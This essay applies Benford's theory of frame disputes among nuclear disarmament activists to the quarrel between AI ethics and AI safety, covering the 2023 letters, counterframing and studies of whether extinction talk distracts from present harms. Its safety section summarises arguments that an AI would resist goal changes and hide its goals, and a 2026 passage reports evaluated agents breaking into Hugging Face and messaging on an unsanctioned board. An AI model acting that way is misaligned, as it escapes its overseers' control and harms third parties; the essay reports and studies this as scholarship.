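# Frame disputes and the split between AI ethics and AI safety

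## What is a frame dispute, and what did Benford find in the nuclear disarmament movement?

A frame dispute is a disagreement among members of a social movement about what the problem is, what to do about it, or how to present it to everyone else. The sociologist Robert Benford introduced the term in a 1993 article on nuclear disarmament groups in Austin, Texas. The concept offers one way of looking at the quarrel between people who stress the harms AI does now and people who stress the catastrophes it might cause.

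In the 1970s and early 1980s, sociologists explained social movements mostly by their money, organisations and political opportunities. From the mid-1980s, Benford, his colleague David Snow and others studied how activists persuade themselves and other people that something is wrong and that they can change it, a question earlier work had largely overlooked. They called this activity framing.

### Frames and the work of framing

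The word "frame" comes from Erving Goffman, whose *Frame Analysis* (1974) dealt with how people work out what is going on around them. Someone who sees two boys wrestling in a park has to decide whether it is a fight or a game before deciding whether to step in. Goffman's frames are "schemata of interpretation", which people use to pick out an event, name it and see what matters in it. Goffman also noticed that people can interpret the same situation differently and then have to negotiate.

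Activists do this more deliberately. Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, define a collective action frame as an action-oriented set of beliefs and meanings that inspires and justifies what a movement organisation does. Like any frame, it simplifies the world, but activists also intend it to win recruits, gain bystanders' sympathy and discourage opponents. The sociologist William Gamson stressed that a collective action frame is more than a sum of private attitudes, because participants have to negotiate a shared meaning. Those negotiations can fail, so movements can expect some quarrelling from the start.

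Benford and Snow divide framing into three core tasks, building on John Wilson's earlier analysis of ideology. Diagnostic framing names a problem and its cause, as when an activist traced the arms race to the power of the weapons industry. Prognostic framing proposes a remedy and a strategy, such as the nuclear freeze, under which both superpowers would stop developing new weapons. Motivational framing gives people reasons to take part, for instance that a nuclear war could come soon and that ordinary citizens have a duty to prevent it.

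A movement can continue even as its prognosis changes considerably. Marullo and colleagues (1996), in *Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction*, surveyed American peace organisations in 1988 and again in 1992, as the Cold War ended. They found an overall shift from bilateral remedies like the freeze towards frames that emphasised multilateralism and global interdependence.

Diagnosis and prognosis also seem to be connected. Some research suggests that the cause activists settle on narrows the remedies they will consider reasonable, though Benford and Snow treat this as an open empirical question. In the nuclear case, a treaty goes some way towards solving the problem if the cause is distrust between two governments, but it leaves the cause in place if capitalism drives the arms race.

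### What Benford found in Austin

*Political Mobilization and the Peace Movement in 1980s U. S. Society* describes a diverse movement looking for a minimal consensus that would let its members protest together. Any such consensus was inevitably moderate, so members who wanted more than the minimum had something to argue about.

Benford wrote his 1987 doctoral thesis at the University of Texas on the nuclear disarmament movement. His article *Frame Disputes within the Nuclear Disarmament Movement* examines disputes within the movement in Austin. Its companion, *You Could Be the 100th Monkey* (Benford, 1993), drew on four years of data.

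Benford distinguished three types of frame dispute. A diagnostic dispute concerns the problem and its causes. Everyone in the movement agreed that nuclear weapons were a threat, but they fought bitterly over why the threat existed. Some groups mainly blamed a general decline in morality, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism or an outdated geopolitical order. Others blamed the superpowers, and then had to decide whether they meant the United States, the Soviet Union or both. *The Role of Ideas*, a textbook chapter on social movements, gives a simpler version of the Austin split, in which some groups wanted to concentrate on underlying causes such as the weapons industry, and others on the policies and politicians that fuelled the arms race. The diagnosis matters in practice because a group needs to know who is responsible to decide whom to pressure.

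A prognostic dispute is about the remedy or the strategy. Benford and Snow take a clear example from Herbert Haines's study of the American movement against the death penalty, which developed two wings. Abolitionists wanted to end capital punishment altogether, while litigators worked to save their clients one at a time. The two wings kept dealing with each other, and each recognised that it needed the other.

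In a frame resonance dispute, activists may agree on both cause and remedy but disagree over, in Benford's words, "how reality should be presented so as to maximize mobilization". *The Role of Ideas* describes a Californian referendum that shows the kind of choice that can set off such a dispute. The first version called for a freeze on nuclear weapons and for moving the money saved to human needs. When polls showed that it would fail, the organisers rewrote it to cover only the weapons, and it passed. People could accept the shorter text without changing their minds about poverty, but an activist who thought that military spending and poverty were one issue could reasonably feel that the organisers had dropped half the cause to win a vote.

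Benford concluded that the disputes both hurt and helped the movement. They were pervasive, and they affected how groups organised and dealt with one another, and how members saw themselves. Other scholars have reported similar findings in the US labour movement, a Black feminist collective and the Ku Klux Klan of the 1920s.

Infighting can also help a movement. *Are You One of Those Women?* (2021) describes one way this happened in the Texas women's movement from the late 1950s to the early 1970s, when organised women were campaigning for an Equal Legal Rights Amendment. Conflict between the groups contributed to what sociologists call a radical flank effect, in which the presence of radicals makes moderates look more acceptable to people in power. One group publicly distanced itself from others, and the conflict helped activists reach important political goals.

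The Austin study covers one movement in one city, so it cannot show how often movements in general quarrel. Factions can have frame disputes for years without splitting. In a chapter on conflict among activists that draws on the anti-nuclear campaigns, Kretschmer uses "schism" only for the formal severing of a relationship, as when members break away because they cannot resolve a conflict.

### Challenges from outside

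Disarmament activists also had to answer people outside the movement. Benford and Snow treat challenges from opponents, bystanders and the media separately from frame disputes, as counterframing, which means trying to rebut, undermine or neutralise another group's version of reality. When activists then try to contain or reverse the damage, they are reframing. Charlotte Ryan's *Prime Time Activism* (1991) calls a running exchange of this sort a framing contest.

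Counterframing puts activists on the defensive, but it can also force them to work out their proposals more clearly. The Chinese students who demonstrated for democracy in 1989 expected the state to call them counter-revolutionaries and their movement "turmoil", so they asked for reforms, and chose tactics that fitted traditional Chinese stories of self-sacrifice and devotion to the community.

The use of these terms is not entirely consistent. Benford (1997), in *An Insider's Critique of the Social Movement Framing Perspective*, writes of both internal and external frame disputes, and Benford and Snow say in passing that framing contests can occur inside a movement. Apart from this loose usage, the distinction between a frame dispute and counterframing depends on membership. If one group announces that another has misunderstood the danger, this is part of a frame dispute if both belong to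 the same movement and counterframing if they do not, even if the words are identical. An observer has to decide who belongs to the movement before choosing the term, and the content of the argument alone will not settle that.

Researchers know surprisingly little about who wins framing contests. Benford and Snow complain that most studies say or imply only that the winners had the most resonant frames, which is a nearly circular explanation.

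### What makes a frame resonate

Resonance is how believable and important a frame seems to its audience. Benford and Snow divide it into credibility and salience, each with three components.

Credibility depends partly on consistency, both among a group's claims and between its claims and its conduct. Operation Rescue, an American anti-abortion group, professed nonviolence but used tactics that broke with the nonviolent tradition, which limited its chances of gaining wider support. Credibility also depends on whether the audience can see something in the world that looks like evidence for the claim. The evidence does not have to be good, as long as some group of possible supporters finds it believable. The speaker matters too. Peace groups recruited former members of the defence and intelligence establishment as speakers, including Admiral Eugene Carroll and Daniel Ellsberg, because audiences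 would find them harder to dismiss as naive.

Salience is how a frame relates to the audience's own life, and it has three parts. Centrality is how much the frame's beliefs and values matter to the people activists want to reach. Experiential commensurability is whether the frame fits what those people have been through. After 1989, for example, many Czech women had little use for feminist talk of equality because the communist state had imposed paid work on them and left them the housework as well. Narrative fidelity is whether the frame matches the stories and myths of the audience's culture.

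Benford and Snow introduce most of the components with the word "hypothetically", and they note that there is little research on consistency and no direct test of how much centrality matters. The American civil rights movement suggests that a faction can win a frame dispute without having the more persuasive frame. The movement's "rights frame" came out of internal battles, but according to the sociologist Steve Valocchi, control of funding, access to political elites and the pattern of state repression decided those battles, not which frame had the greatest cultural resonance.

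Even a persuasive frame can harm the people who promote it. In the companion study, Benford identified four "vocabularies of motive", or stock reasons for taking part: the severity of the threat, its urgency, the efficacy of collective action, and the propriety of acting, meaning the duty to act. These sometimes conflicted. When activists stressed how terrible and how close nuclear war was, they weakened their own sense that they could prevent it. They compensated by appealing to duty, which gives a person reason to act even when success looks doubtful. This finding comes from a close study of one movement, and Benford and Snow call for more research on when each vocabulary takes hold and how much it affects participation.

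### Criticisms of the framing approach

Benford himself made some of the sharpest criticisms of framing research, four years after the Austin article. He argued that researchers tended to start from a movement that had succeeded in mobilising people, look back at what its activists had said, and credit the words with the success. That reasoning is circular unless someone also studies cases in which similar framing failed, and few people had. His list of frames from published work runs to dozens, including a "killer drunk" frame, a "devil's bargain" frame and a "doomsday" frame of his own, and he thought the word "frame" had become a cliché. In his view, researchers were cataloguing frames when they should have been studying how people make, contest and change them. They also relied on leaders, newspapers and official documents, and so heard little from ordinary members.

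The circularity charge applies more strongly to the claim that the disputes helped or harmed the Austin movement than to the description of the disputes, which does not depend on whether the movement succeeded. Testing that claim would require a comparison with similar movements that quarrelled less. Systematic comparisons have begun to appear. Daniel Cress and Snow studied 15 organisations of homeless people in eight American cities and found that clear diagnostic or prognostic frames were the condition that appeared most consistently across the different routes to success. Benford and Snow acknowledge that one such study does not settle the matter.

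Oliver and Johnston raised a different objection, about the concept itself, in *What a Good Idea! Ideologies and Frames in Social Movement Research* (2000). They argued that sociologists had come to use "frame" as another word for ideology and had lost a useful distinction. They define an ideology as a theory of how society works combined with values and norms about changing it. People learn ideologies slowly, through study, argument and long contact with others who hold them. A frame contains less, and people with opposed ideologies can use the same one. In the American abortion conflict, both sides frame the issue in terms of rights, one speaking of the fetus's right to life and the other of a woman's right to control her own life.

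Oliver and Johnston applied this to Austin, arguing that most of Benford's disputes came from a continuing battle among moderates, liberals and leftist radicals who held competing theories of society. They thought this common source mattered more than the differences among his three types of dispute. A study of activists in Vancouver had found similar political strands under different labels. Oliver and Johnston said frame theory could describe such disputes but not explain why they happened. If they are right, better wording will resolve few of these disputes, because an activist who blames capitalism for the arms race and one who blames a particular president disagree about far more than emphasis.

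Snow and Benford, in *Clarifying the Relationship between Framing and Ideology*, replied that they had never proposed to give up the concept of ideology. They agreed that framing and ideology differ, and conceded that they had glossed over the relation between them. In their account, ideology is both a resource and a constraint, because activists build frames from pieces of existing ideologies. They also doubted that most people's values and beliefs are as coherent as the word "ideology" suggests. Framing has the further advantage that researchers can observe it directly in meetings.

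The reply does not address Oliver and Johnston's reading of the Austin disputes. If that reading is right, the three types still help describe what a dispute is about, but to explain who takes which side, a researcher also has to know what the factions believed beforehand.

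## What do AI ethics and AI safety disagree about?

AI ethics and AI safety are two communities of researchers and advocates who worry about what AI does to society. People in AI ethics focus mainly on harms AI causes now, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour abuse. People in AI safety focus mainly on the danger that highly capable AI will escape human control, or that someone will use it to cause a catastrophe. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the two names meant nearly the same thing until 2022, when he began a year's leave to work on safety at OpenAI and learned that the communities "despise each other". Häggström calls the remark exaggerated but sees more truth in it than he would like (*On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, 2024).

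Benford developed his types of dispute by studying disarmament groups, so applying them to the disagreement between AI ethics and AI safety takes some interpretation. Much of that disagreement is about diagnosis.

### What each side thinks is wrong

The ethics case begins with harm from AI systems already in use. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an essay sympathetic to the ethics side, lists policing that falls hardest on people of colour, hiring systems that mark down women's résumés, and contractors in Kenya who did traumatic work for OpenAI at low pay. Most of the people harmed already had little power. Ethics researchers trace the harm to society and to the organisations that use AI, because a model learns from the records of an unequal society and a company or police force then applies it on a large scale. Roytburg and Miller (2025)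 explain in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that these researchers ask whose values and interests a system's objective represents, while safety researchers tend to ask whether the developers specified the objective correctly. For example, a hiring system can be unjust even when it does exactly what an employer wants.

The case for AI safety starts from what AI may become able to do. Häggström argues that a machine could be vastly better than people at whatever it takes to seize power, and that developers may build one fairly soon. He warns that unless they take great care over the machine's goals, it may put those goals ahead of human welfare. He thinks such a machine is possible because evolution produced human intelligence through a crude local search, which is unlikely to have found the best possible design.

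The claim about goals rests on two ideas. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any final goal is compatible with high intelligence, so a highly intelligent machine could have making paper clips as its only goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, nearly any final goal gives an intelligent agent reason to preserve itself, acquire resources and resist changes to its goals. Such an agent would also have reason to hide its goals until it was strong enough to overcome human opposition, so a good result on a safety test would be hard to interpret. It would not need robots if it could persuade or trick people into acting for it.

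Häggström admits this is not a proof. The philosophers Müller and Cannon object that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out that killing people to make paper clips is wrong. Häggström replies that they confuse facts with values, since nothing guarantees the machine would share this human judgement.

The two sides also trust different kinds of evidence. Ethics researchers can point to people whom an existing system has harmed. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports their complaint that safety researchers assign probabilities to catastrophes without evidence and don't explain how AI would cause them. Safety researchers answer that waiting for direct evidence could be fatal. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) quotes the computer scientist Benjamin Rosman, who says that engineers usually release something, see what goes wrong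 and revise it, but that with AI there may be only one chance to get some things right.

Bristow and colleagues think one root of the split is disagreement over how likely uncontrollable AI is. Someone who puts the chance near zero has little reason to accept expensive precautions, while someone who thinks it likely can accept every finding about bias and still rank bias second. Even if the sides agreed on the probability, they would still disagree about some things. Bristow and colleagues find mainly utilitarian values in safety research, which aims to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations. Ethics researchers give priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

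### What each side wants done

Ethics researchers mostly want to give rights and influence to the people AI affects. Mitchell (2024), who once oversaw ethical AI research at Google, proposed in testimony to the US Senate that people harmed by AI should have recourse. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute wants the public to have a say in whether anyone uses AI at all, and under what conditions.

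Safety researchers put more weight on the AI system itself. They work on alignment (giving AI goals that match human values) and interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a model). They also favour rules that apply above some threshold of capability. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argues for overseeing the most capable models to protect public safety. Häggström reports a growing feeling among safety researchers that alignment research will not be enough and that someone may have to slow AI development. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, believes that any superintelligence built with current methods would be uncontrollable and would kill everyone; if he is right, little short of halting development would help.

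| | AI ethics | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Main harm | Discrimination, surveillance, exploited labour | Loss of control over AI, possibly human extinction |
| Who suffers | Mostly people with little power | Potentially everyone |
| Main cause | Organisations that build and use AI in an unequal society | AI goals that conflict with human ones, and competition between developers |
| Typical evidence | Records of systems in use | Theoretical arguments, forecasts, tests of advanced models |
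| Distinctive remedies | Recourse, labour protection, public participation | Alignment research, capability thresholds, a slowdown or halt |

AI ethics and AI safety agree more on remedies than on what the problems are. *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, endorses two proposals from the AI Now Institute, which belongs to the ethics side: legal liability for developers, and scrutiny of their data and design choices. It also backs the human oversight requirements in the European Union's draft AI Act. The Center gave its own reasons alongside the ethics ones. It agreed that scrutiny of training data could reduce bias and stop companies from profiting from copyrighted work without paying for it, and added that scrutiny could help prevent AI from learning the wrong goals and would slow a dangerous pace of research.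 Groups that support the same rule for different reasons may still disagree over how to write it.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) found a similar pattern in research papers when they compared 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. Participatory methods and institutional transparency appeared almost only in the ethics papers, and most work on models' internal mechanisms appeared only in the safety papers. Both fields studied how to elicit human values, test AI systems and govern them, but their aims differed. Ethics researchers treated governance mainly as a way to assign liability, while safety researchers treated it mainly as a way to keep systems technically reliable.

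### The letters of 2023

On March 22, 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with existential risk, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter had 27,565 signatures by early May. In a footnote on AI's "profound risks", the institute cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the environmental costs and biases of large language models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, responded on March 31 with a statement criticising the letter.

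The two sides shared some concerns. The institute warned of propaganda, job losses and loss of control, and objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". The four authors worried about fake media, concentrated power, the exploitation of workers and the theft of data. They disagreed about the cause. The institute described laboratories caught in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody could understand or reliably control. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, blamed competitive pressure, which he called Moloch, after the monster in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl". The *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, says the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes a further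 passage in which the four authors call the race "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive". Disarmament activists in Austin had divided in a similar way, some blaming runaway technology and others the defence industry.

On the prognosis, the institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. It also called for outside audits, liability, new regulators, tracking of computing power and watermarks on AI-generated content. The four authors wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of the institute's recommendations, including watermarking, and said they had proposed them in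 2021. The pause was harder to reconcile with their diagnosis, because it would have left every existing system in use. Mitchell also said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4.

The critics also said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the good recommendations, and objected to phrases such as "powerful digital minds". They thought the wording was false as well as unhelpful, so much of what looks like a resonance dispute was about diagnosis. By contrast, the organisers of the Californian freeze referendum could cut a clause about human needs without anyone having to change their beliefs.

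Some signatories did not accept the institute's whole frame. Struckman and Kupiec wrote to 143 early signatories and heard from 37. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not share the letter's apocalyptic scenario. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Many signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public, and their worries included power concentration and the environment, both familiar concerns in AI ethics. The sample is small and self-selected, but it suggests that the two diagnoses were mixed among the signatories.

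The 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety published on May 30, avoided most of these arguments by naming no cause and no specific remedy. Its signatories said only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center said it wanted to make the most severe risks easier to discuss and to show how many experts took them seriously.

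The statement depended heavily on the credibility of its signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Peace groups had recruited former defence insiders for a similar reason, but the AI executives were still building the technology. Fortune (2023) repeated a criticism of the earlier letter, that it drew attention to possible long-term risks and away from propaganda and bias. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) had said that it was crucial to address the harms people already felt, but the one-sentence statement did not mention them.

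### Attacks on the other side's frame

In some of the arguments since 2023, one side has tried to discredit the other's frame, which counts as counterframing if the two communities are separate movements. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the most elaborate attempt. In a 2024 paper presented on DAIR's page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they trace the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to eugenics. The connection runs through transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, whose initials form the acronym TESCREAL. Transhumanists want to enhance human beings through technology, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the far future. According to Häggström, Torres concludes that people should not trust even the safety researchers who call for a slowdown, because those researchers will join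 the race to superintelligence once they think they have solved alignment.

Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label "TESCREAL" explains anything. Häggström concedes part of the charge, noting that the heads of the three leading laboratories signed the extinction statement and kept racing, and that until about 2022 safety researchers hardly dared to talk about slowing AI down. But he objects to "grievance archaeology", his term for searching for a movement's disreputable ancestors instead of answering its argument. Bristow and colleagues note that the critics themselves are unsure how many AI developers and researchers hold these beliefs. A movement's ancestry may be a reason to watch who gains influence over AI, but it has no bearing on whether a superintelligent machine would share human goals. Häggström also thinks the case for AI safety doesn't depend on longtermism,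 since everyone now alive is at risk.

Another charge is that talk of doom serves AI companies. Bristow and colleagues describe how it could make a product sound powerful, which attracts investors and recruits, and encourage costly rules that large firms can afford and small ones cannot. It could also divert regulators from copyright and surveillance. Häggström dismisses the stronger claim, that people raise the alarm on purpose to distract from these issues, as a conspiracy theory. The weaker claim, that the alarm benefits companies whatever the intent, is harder to dismiss because a warning can be both true and profitable. Some ethics researchers ask only that safety researchers acknowledge this benefit, whether or not the risk is real. That request seems reasonable and requires no concession about extinction.

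People on the safety side usually respond by ranking the dangers. Hinton told *Rolling Stone* in 2023 that the more serious threat was machines replacing humans as the leading intelligence, "even though bias and discrimination are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Hinton without that final clause. In the full remark, Hinton ranks bias and discrimination second but does not dismiss them, though someone who works on discrimination may still object to second place. Mitchell had told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Whether attention to extinction takes anything away from work on present harms is a separate, empirical question.

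Critics also say that ethics work is too narrow or not technical enough. Roytburg and Miller describe the complaint that engineers cannot easily translate a call for "justice" into a change to a model's design or training. This is true of some recommendations, but ethics researchers have also produced mathematical work on the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, and practical tools such as standard documentation for datasets. The complaint also depends on the safety field's view that the problem lies in the model. If the problem is how an employer uses a model, a better model may not fix it.

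### Grievances and stereotypes

Häggström expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but he found that such calls came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. Although he leans towards safety himself, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found a similar imbalance, with 26 ethics papers and six safety papers rejecting the other field's framing outright. They used an AI model to classify the papers and checked some of its work by hand. The vast majority of papers in both fields did not engage with the dispute, and the count leaves out social media, where much of the dispute takes place.

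The imbalance does not show that one side behaved worse. Bristow and colleagues record that safety advocates dismissed ethics concerns as "pet issues" and gloated over their own media coverage, and that some people who raised algorithmic harms suffered professionally for it. Ethics researchers also believe that the safety side has more money and better access to government, which some safety researchers dispute. A group that feels ignored has more reason to attack the frame that gets the attention. Safety researchers complain that critics call them pseudo-religious or describe language models as "spicy autocorrect" without answering their arguments. Häggström speculates that ethics researchers dismiss existential risk for psychological reasons, such as a habit of joking about science fiction. He admits this is the most speculative part of his essay, and it is unlikely to persuade the researchers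 it describes.

Both sides also stereotype each other in their arguments. In the caricature that Bristow and colleagues describe, ethics people care only about social harms and think all the excitement about AI is hype, while safety people care only about extinction and see a purely technical problem. Neither side fits this caricature well. The pause letter called for liability and protection against propaganda, and ethics researchers now study how users get around chatbots' safeguards, a standard safety topic. But the two sides still disagree about how likely a loss of control is and whose interests come first.

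### New evidence in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. In 2024, Häggström could cite only isolated and fairly harmless signs of deception in GPT-4. Safety researchers can now cite a real attack by agents that got past their developer's limits, though it does not show that such agents would try to take over the world.

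The ethics side gained evidence from lawsuits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that Florida sued the company in June and eight more state attorneys general followed in October. The attorneys general allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users. These are allegations, but they concern harm to identifiable people from a product already on sale, the kind of harm ethics researchers have asked regulators to put first.

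Researchers on either side can accept both events without changing their diagnosis. An ethics researcher can blame the break-in on a company that ran a risky test without adequate safeguards. A safety researcher can see a chatbot that encourages delusions as a small alignment failure and expect worse from a more capable system.

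## Does concern about extinction crowd out concern about present harms?

Many people in AI ethics believe that talk of extinction takes attention and money away from harms AI is already causing. This "distraction argument" spread in 2023, after the pause letter and the extinction statement. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

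The argument is that the public, funders and legislators have limited attention and money, and that warnings about extinction use up some of what would otherwise have gone to problems such as discrimination and surveillance.

Hardly anyone denies that attention is limited, but people disagree about where the attention to extinction comes from. Erich Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI*, points out that it could come from subjects unrelated to AI. Alarm about one danger of AI could also make people look harder at the others. He complains that both sides asserted their views without checking them. The only mechanism he found was in a *Noema* essay by Blake Richards and three colleagues, who observed that people take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so public debate concentrates on the same subject.

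*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs a more political version of the argument. This version builds on the charge that talk of doom attracts investment to AI companies. It adds that such talk lets technology executives dominate the policy debate and steer it towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. The paper finds little support for any of these links. It argues that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry, and that executives already had the money and power to be heard. Companies would also take a risk by frightening people on purpose, since frightened voters may want regulation now. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The paper does concede that some trade-offs are real. Removing biased and toxic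 material from training data is an obvious priority for someone worried about discrimination, but may look ineffective to someone worried about superintelligence.

Grunewald, who works in AI governance and places himself nearer the safety side, came to think that the underlying disagreement is over the size of the risks, a view similar to that of Bristow and colleagues. The size of the risks affects whether diverting attention or resources from present harms would be justified, but not whether it has happened. Extinction warnings might reduce public concern about present harms, shift research effort and money, or change policy. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because a few foundation officers or legislators can redirect money or change the law without any change in public opinion.

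### Public concern

The best test of public concern so far is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two political scientists ran three preregistered experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people from the online survey platform Prolific. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

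Three groups of participants read five headlines with short lead texts, about either the existential risks, the immediate risks or the benefits of AI. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

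The existential headlines did change minds about existential risk. They raised the rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. Their effect on ratings of immediate harms, which is what the distraction argument concerns, was much less consistent:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
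|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the increase in Study 1 is clearly distinguishable from chance. The fall in perceived impact in Study 2 fits the distraction argument but narrowly misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The fall did not recur in Study 3, which had more participants and asked each person to rate every statement instead of one per category. But Study 3 had no British participants, so it can't rule out an effect confined to Britain. Participants in Study 3 rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely.

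The experiment's brief exposure can't show the effects of years of news coverage. Participants could also rate both dangers highly, whereas an editor has to choose what goes on the front page. A story about extinction may replace one about biased hiring software, and readers then never learn about the software. The experiment did not test for this because it compared people who read about extinction with people who read nothing.

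*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a reply from the safety side, treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which is a stronger conclusion than they can support. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, more carefully treats the result as evidence against a simple version of the claim about individuals. It leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

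Daniel Friedrich reached a similar result in a survey of 82 people with a slightly different design. He varied whether respondents thought about AI safety or AI bias first. Those who started with safety reported more support for policies against bias, and concern about the two problems was positively correlated (r = 0.28). The survey adds little evidence because it was a four-week course project with a small student sample, and the order of the questions had a significant effect in only one direction.

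Grunewald looked at attention outside the laboratory. Google searches for most of the ethics advocates and organisations he checked held steady or rose after the spring of 2023, when extinction was in the news. Ethics advocates also gained Twitter followers faster than before. He then estimated how searches about existential risk affected searches on other topics. Most effects were indistinguishable from zero, though interest in copyright seemed to fall by 0.3 standard deviations and interest in the Algorithmic Justice League seemed to rise by the same amount. He calls this evidence weak because other events could have affected both kinds of search.

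Psychologists have studied the same idea in other fields under the name "finite pool of worry". In *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and found little sign that the pandemic had reduced their concern about climate change. Other studies did find a drop in worry or attention, and the review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* describes the evidence as mixed.

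Extinction warnings also probably don't hold the public's attention well enough to crowd out much else. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and policy groups and tested messages themselves, report that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation. Concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. In Benford's terms, the extinction frame has limited resonance with the general public. It could still persuade donors and officials, who decide what gets funded.

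### Research papers

Silva and Oduro (2026) argue in *Whose Safety?* that AI safety has overshadowed AI ethics and moved political attention away from harms to the public, especially to Black people. To measure the change in research, they used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 (6.4%), and in 2025 they outnumbered ethics papers for the first time.

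Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 over the same years, and their share of conference papers rose from about 4.6% to 6.0%. The conferences nearly tripled in size, and most of their papers are about neither ethics nor safety, so the new safety researchers could have come from anywhere in machine learning. Showing that safety work displaced ethics work would require evidence that particular people, or the students and reviewers they depend on, had moved from ethics to safety.

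One figure fits the distraction argument better. The ethics share at the seven conferences on machine learning and language processing fell to 4.2% in 2025, probably from a peak after 2020. The specialist ethics conferences published 138 papers in 2020, and if even half of those were ethics papers, the ethics share at the other seven conferences was below 4% that year. So ethics may have become somewhat less common recently at the largest conferences, while remaining more common there than at the start.

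Exactly when safety overtook ethics depends on how Silva and Oduro sorted the papers. They gave each paper one label for its main focus, so a paper about both subjects counted only once. They usually labeled work on social bias in language models as ethics. They also defined safety narrowly, as work on misalignment, misuse and loss of control in highly capable systems, and put most work on robustness and explanation in a separate class. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety, Silva and Oduro gave only 27% that label. With a broader definition, safety would have started from a much higher base, and its growth might look less dramatic.

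Silva and Oduro also found that only 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, against 78% of ethics abstracts. Part of that gap follows from their definitions, since they defined ethics as research on such harms and did not count a mention of catastrophic risk alone as a mention of harm. The safety figure was about 11% in both halves of the period, so safety researchers did not turn away from present harms as the field grew.

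Few of the 2,182 safety papers were directly about catastrophe either. Control of AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk together accounted for 28 of them. Nearly three quarters were about interpretability, attacks on models to find their weaknesses, or alignment training. With so few papers about extinction, it is hard to say that fear of it displaced ethics in this literature, although that fear may have motivated some of the funding and researchers.

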